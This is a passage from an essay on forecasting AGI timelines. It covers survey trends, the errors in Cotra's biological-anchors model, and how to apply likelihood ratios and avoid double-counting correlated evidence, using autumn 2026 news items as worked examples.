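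Katja Grace (2021) doubted the comparison with the smoke experiment. In a filmed rerun, people sitting with actors stayed put even while a fire alarm rang. *Beyond fire alarms*, a discussion of Grace's argument, adds that worry about climate change, the ozone hole and nuclear weapons didn't become acceptable at a single moment either. Evidence built up, a few people risked looking silly, and others followed. That describes the past few years of AI better than the smoke experiment does, but it doesn't show when AGI will arrive.

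A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay described a case in which no measure could work. If you roll a 20-sided die until it shows a 1, the expected number of rolls remaining stays at 20, even just before the roll that succeeds. If AGI depends on one lucky idea, it is like the die, and there is no distance to measure. If it depends on adding computing power and many small improvements, it is more like the water, and a thermometer would work once somebody found the boiling point. Continual learning could be either, since models' note-taking has improved steadily but learning in the weights may still need the right idea.

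## How to weigh a new piece of evidence about AGI

Because nobody can measure how much work remains before AGI, forecasters have to revise their estimates as new evidence appears. Many have recorded their forecasts in recent years, so we can check which kinds of evidence helped them predict accurately.

### Eighteen months of forecasts

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI forecasts with actual progress and found that nearly everyone had expected too little. Superforecasters, the people with the best record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Only the heads of AI companies tended to be too optimistic, and only slightly. When they promised something in six months, expecting it in six to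 18 months would have been a good forecast.

Todd's own forecasts were also too low. In August 2025 he joined LEAP, a panel of scientists, company leaders, economists and superforecasters who answer questions about AI every month. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. His forecasts were higher than most of the panel's, but AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also expected AI to score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

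Forecasts of revenue were also too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but they had reached $100 billion by July. In *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years, the largest AI company was earning $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion. Todd's median forecast for the end of the year, $225 billion across the leading companies, may be too high.

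Todd gives two reasons for his low forecasts. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he often put his forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He also misread small gains in test scores. If scores are growing exponentially, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, though it looks more like going from 10% to 12%. (This stops working as scores approach 100%.)

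Some forecasters did much better by looking only a year ahead. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared AI Digest's survey forecasts for that year with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer tasks, the median was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The worst miss was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where the median was 20 points too low. The FrontierMath score these respondents expected by the end of 2025 would have startled Todd's panel even at the end of 2026.

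Few people foresaw how soon AI would solve major problems in mathematics. According to Todd, AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions with a million-dollar prize each. AI seems to have solved one of them, about the Navier–Stokes equations for the flow of fluids, in September 2026, about 28 years earlier. The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, another of the seven, followed in November. Todd had given a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or help substantially, by 2040. That is about 4% a year if spread evenly over 15 years, and AI seems to have done it in the first year.

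### Researchers' moving dates

Katja Grace's team at AI Impacts has asked AI researchers four times when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. AI Impacts calls this high-level machine intelligence. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) lists the years by which researchers gave it a 50% chance of happening.

| Survey | 50% date | Years away |
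|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

The expected wait fell by 27 years between the first survey and the last, which were eight years apart, so 19 of those years came from researchers changing their minds. The biggest change came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when, according to AI Impacts, the expected time to human-level performance fell by one to five decades, depending on the question. ChatGPT came out between those two surveys.

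The trend is more reliable than any of the dates. In the latest survey, researchers put the automation of every occupation at 2098, 56 years after the date they gave for machines being able to do every task. That gap makes little sense if they took both questions literally, and the survey's organisers can't fully explain it. The dates also depend on statistical choices. Each researcher gives only three pairs of years and probabilities, so analysts have to choose how to fit a curve to each person's answers and how to combine the curves (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*).

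The sample has limits too. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. For the latest round, the organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses and analysed 1,580 responses. They think people at the leading AI companies are under-represented because those companies now publish less. The answers also predate all AI developments in 2025 and 2026.

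If you expect next year's news to make you think AGI is nearer, you should already think so now, because a sound estimate is as likely to be too high as too low given what you know. Researchers' dates have moved earlier three times out of three. That is a reason to suspect that they still adjust too slowly, though three surveys are not many and the first change was only two years. Individual forecasters sometimes move their dates later. In late 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, moved his from about 2027 to about 2030.

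### What went wrong with biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast used AI-specific trends more than any other forecast of its time, and its central date, in the 2050s, now looks much too late. Scott Alexander explains why in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* on Astral Codex Ten.

Cotra first estimated how much computation it would take to train an AGI, by averaging several guesses based on biology. Cotra then estimated how fast the computation available to developers was growing. Better algorithms count as extra computation here, because they get more out of the same chips. The date follows from:

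years left = log(computation needed ÷ computation available) ÷ log(yearly growth)

Cotra came close on how much companies would spend and how fast computing would get cheaper, and so more or less predicted today's boom in data centres. But Cotra was wrong about algorithms, assuming they would become about 30% more efficient a year. According to figures from Epoch AI, the real rate is about 200%, meaning that each year the same result takes a third as much computation.

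The 30% came mainly from one paper, which measured the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012. By 2019 that had fallen 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. Cotra suspected that progress on such a narrow test would overstate progress towards AGI and assumed a halving time about twice as long. Later research found that the measured speed of progress can differ by a factor of ten between tasks, because researchers have already found most of the improvements for easy tasks like AlexNet's but have many left to find for the hardest ones. Cotra had warned readers about this part of the model, having spent "the least time thinking about algorithmic progress".

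An error in a growth rate can move the forecast date of AGI by decades. Suppose AGI needs a trillion times as much effective computation as GPT-3 did, and actual computing power grows 3.6-fold a year, as it recently has. With Cotra's estimate of 30% a year for algorithmic progress, that takes about 18 years, and with the actual rate of 200% it takes about 12. But spending can't grow this fast forever. If computing power grew only 1.4-fold a year, the same increase would take 46 years at Cotra's rate and 19 at the actual one.

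Cotra was right to follow trends in AI but used a poor measure for one of them. Alexander also thinks the biological guesses match how far AI has come and how far it seems to have left to go, but that is only an impression.

### AI trends or base rates

Forecasters can extend recent trends in AI or start from base rates, meaning how often comparable things have happened. Todd found that superforecasters, who usually start from base rates, did worst. He had expected four things to drive progress: larger training runs, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning at the time of use, and software that turns models into agents. All four are specific to AI and have kept working. Todd also reports an estimate that AI has moved 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, which makes that scenario one of the more accurate forecasts despite its reputation for being extreme.

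This is good evidence that AI trends are a better guide than base rates to what AI will do in the next year or two. It is weaker than the number of forecasts suggests, because nearly all of them cover the same 18 months, when AI progress sped up. If AI had stalled in 2025, the people who relied on base rates would have been more accurate on most of the questions. Todd also chose which forecasts to score, and had publicly argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility.

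Earlier forecasters may instead have expected AI to progress too fast. An analysis of 64 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus in 2021, which Open Philanthropy (2023) mentions, found weak and inconclusive signs that they had. A forecaster who responds to Todd's results by predicting faster progress on every question may be correcting for an error that won't recur. Base rates also did well on the economy. Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on GDP or employment by now, and it has had little.

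Nobody can score forecasts of AGI yet. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, superforecasters in a 2022 tournament gave a 50% chance of advanced AI by 2060, and about a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. They last updated their forecasts a month before ChatGPT came out, and the second forecast can't be scored until 2030. Davidson's prior, which gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, will take longer to score.

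Skill at forecasting ordinary questions may not carry over to AGI. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, such as who will win an election. He thinks the open problem is how quickly that success fades on unusual questions. When AGI will arrive is a very unusual question, so a good record on elections or benchmarks should count only a little toward trusting a forecast about it.

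### Five questions to ask about the news

A forecaster who accepts all this can still use base rates for a starting estimate, as Davidson did, and then adjust it for AI-specific evidence. These questions help to decide by how much:

1. How likely would this be if AGI were forty years off?
2. Would it raise the odds of an unrelated technology as much?
3. Which missing part of AGI does it bear on?
4. Have I already counted something with the same cause?
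5. What did I say beforehand would change my mind?

People tend to ask only how well the news fits with AGI being near, and almost any good news about AI fits. Imagining that AGI will arrive in 2066 makes you estimate the other half of the likelihood ratio, which is how likely the same news would be if AGI were far off. In that world, AI could still be useful, profitable and improving for decades without matching people across almost all intellectual work, so much of today's news would appear there too.

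Forty years is only one way for AGI to be far, and the news may look quite different if AGI is 15 years off. Suppose a result has the following chances of happening, depending on when AGI arrives:

| AGI arrives | Before the news | Chance of the news | After the news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 20% | 0.60 | 33% |
| In 10 to 25 years | 40% | 0.45 | 50% |
| Later or never | 40% | 0.15 | 17% |

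Someone who compared only the first and last rows would get a likelihood ratio of 4 and raise their probability of AGI within ten years from 20% to 50%. Including the middle row raises it only to 33%. The news is strong evidence against AGI being forty years away, but much weaker evidence that it is less than ten years away.

The earlier question about unrelated technologies filters out evidence of general progress. Naming what AI still lacks also filters out evidence of further success at what it already does well. If AI lacks continual learning and open-ended judgement, success on another test of problems with checkable answers is little evidence of either, however hard the problems are.

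It helps to write down in advance what you expect, because almost any result looks predictable afterwards. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) does this well. In each of five areas (playing games, logistics, video, game design and mathematics), it gives AI about an 80% chance of doing one task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of doing a harder one. The easier game-playing task was to play Pokémon or something similar at least as well as a typical ten-year-old, without special training for it. If AI fails most of the easier tasks, the forecasts were too optimistic, and if it manages most of the harder ones, they were too pessimistic. Covering several areas helps because a surprise in only one could be luck.

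### Four news items from autumn 2026

On 17 November Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for AI, reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, twice as much as a year earlier. About 93% came from data centres, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (November 2026). These sales help AI far more than fusion or medicine, so they aren't general progress. But companies would also buy chips on this scale if AI were merely very profitable and AGI were forty years off. The sales also don't show progress on any ability that AI lacks, though they mean developers will have more computing power to look for one.

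*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) rates capital investment as one of the more robust signals about AI, along with growth in computing power. It rates scaling laws (the regular way models improve with more computing power and data) as medium and predictions of particular years as low. These ratings measure how consistent and independent a signal is, not how well it predicts when AGI will arrive. Investors can also be wrong, and companies may spend heavily because they fear falling behind a rival. Nvidia's revenue adds little evidence for anyone who has already counted the spending plans of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta, because much of that revenue comes from their spending.

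On 9 September, Insilico Medicine gave the first patient in a Phase 3 trial a dose of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that it found with AI. The company's announcement, *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (September 2026), describes this as the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well. The trial raises the odds of new treatments for diseases of ageing more than it raises the odds of AGI. A drug reaches Phase 3 only after years of earlier trials in people, so the AI that found rentosertib is much older than today's models. A specialised system that finds drugs is also about as likely if AGI is forty years off as if it is near.

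Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, the best result in its comparison. The coding company Cognition had launched this test only weeks before, to grade whether the person in charge of a software project would accept an AI's changes. A new record alone is no evidence that AGI is near, because models set records every month and would do so even if AGI were far off. A score is evidence to the extent that it differs from what people expected, and hardly anyone had time to form an expectation for a test this new. The test does at least bear on something AI has been weak at, producing work that a demanding colleague would accept. A score of 90% within a year would be stronger evidence than this record.

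METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before is the strongest of the four pieces of evidence. The finding surprised METR's team, and it bears on whether AI can help build better AI. The speedup would also do little for fusion, at least directly. We might still see it if AGI were forty years away because, as Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argues, researchers could be moving faster in a direction that doesn't lead to AGI. But many people who expected a long wait also expected AI to be of little use to researchers, and they should at least change their minds about that.

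With invented but reasonable numbers, each item alone would move a 20% estimate as follows:

| News | Chance if AGI is near | Chance if AGI is far | Likelihood ratio | 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's revenue doubles | 0.60 | 0.45 | 1.3 | 25% |
| AI-found drug enters Phase 3 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 1.05 | 21% |
| Record on FrontierCode 2.0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.25 | 24% |
| Anthropic's progress doubles | 0.45 | 0.15 | 3 | 43% |

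Somebody else could reasonably put METR's finding at 1.5 or 5. There is much less room to disagree about the drug trial.

### Three results with one cause

Multiplying the ratios in that table is correct only if the items are independent, given whether AGI is near or far. METR's estimate is based largely on an index of benchmark scores, so a benchmark record and METR's finding are partly the same evidence.

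The mistake can be very large. Suppose you start at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and see three impressive results, each with a likelihood ratio of 4. If you treat them as independent:

new odds = 0.25 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 16, a probability of about 94%

Now suppose that all three have one cause, a new training method that makes models much better at work a computer can check. There is a 60% chance that developers would have found this method by now if AGI is near, and a 12% chance if it is far. With the method, each result has a 90% chance of happening, and without it, 3.5%. For a single result:

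chance if near = (0.60 × 0.90) + (0.40 × 0.035) ≈ 0.554

chance if far = (0.12 × 0.90) + (0.88 × 0.035) ≈ 0.139

The ratio is 4, as before. But for all three results together:

chance if near = (0.60 × 0.90³) + (0.40 × 0.035³) ≈ 0.437

chance if far = (0.12 × 0.90³) + (0.88 × 0.035³) ≈ 0.088

The ratio is now only 5, so the odds rise to 1.25 and the probability to about 56%. The first result raises the probability from 20% to 50% because it shows that developers probably have the new method. The other two mostly confirm this and together add about six percentage points. Further results of the same kind would add almost nothing.

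A result with a different cause would add much more evidence. In the earlier example, METR's staff had a 50% chance of finding AI-designed tests useful if AGI is near and a 10% chance if it is far. If that finding were independent of the new training method, it would raise the probability that AGI is near from 56% to about 86%. You can count each cause once and still learn from new results, as long as they could have come out differently given what you already know.

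People's opinions often share causes as well. Sarma and colleagues argue that earlier dates from surveys, prediction markets and models of computing power are a stronger signal together than any one alone. This is true to the extent that the methods are independent, but they also warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and can make the same errors. LEAP's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) found that panellists expected a bigger impact from AI than they had nine months before. If they changed their minds because of results you had already counted, their new forecasts add little evidence.

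*Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), from the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, shows how pieces of evidence can overlap. Anthropic's staff estimated that AI's boost to their coding had risen from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. The part above 1 grew twelvefold, so it doubled about every two months. The forecasters lengthened this doubling time to about 3.5 months because one unusually good model had inflated the gain. Kokotajlo used five months, partly out of respect for the opinions of two other researchers. A reader who treats the staff estimates, METR's finding and Kokotajlo's forecast as separate evidence counts much of the same acceleration three times.

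### What would change the experts' minds

Sarma and colleagues reviewed AGI forecasting for RAND, an American research organisation, in April 2026. They traced experts' disagreements to three questions and considered what evidence would settle each. Language models drafted most of the text, and the four authors directed and checked the work.

The central question is whether today's methods, with more computing power and data, are enough for AGI. Both sides expect benchmark scores to keep rising, so a rise doesn't help decide between them. The review suggests watching models whose training costs $10 billion or more. If these do well on tasks unlike their training data, on reasoning about causes, and on long problems with many steps, that would support the view that current methods are enough, while continued brittleness despite far more computing power would support the sceptics. An AI that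 invented a new basic design for AI would also be strong evidence, because some sceptics hold that current systems can't invent whatever should replace them.

Some of that evidence already exists. In April the review described leading models as well below expert level on ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath, and named tests of this kind as the indicator to watch. By autumn the best models had scored above 90% on both. Anyone who accepted the indicator in April should now be more confident that current methods can reason about unfamiliar problems. Sceptics may object that these tests have fixed answers, and the review acknowledges that nobody has a reliable way to tell real generalisation from very sophisticated reuse of training data. But sceptics need to say in advance which test would persuade them.

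Experts also disagree about how fast AI would improve once it could do AI research. On this question, the review recommends checking how much of that research AI does. It proposes doubting long timelines if AI completes multi-week software projects on its own or substantially automates more than half of AI research. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development in August, which is about halfway to the second threshold if the two measures are comparable.

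The review warns that a rising share might show only that companies need more automation to keep up their old pace. METR's assessment addresses part of this worry because METR estimated the output of the research, which is how fast the models were improving. In April, only the companies could see the most useful data, but METR has since seen some of them.

The last disagreement, over how quickly AGI would change the economy, has little to do with when it will arrive. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers were 19% slower with AI tools, though they believed they had been 20% faster. Electricity took decades to raise measured productivity. If new technologies usually take years to affect the economy, we should expect no visible effect on growth now, whether AGI is three years away or forty. The lack of one, which sceptics sometimes cite as a sign that AGI is far off, would then have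 a likelihood ratio close to 1, just like general progress.
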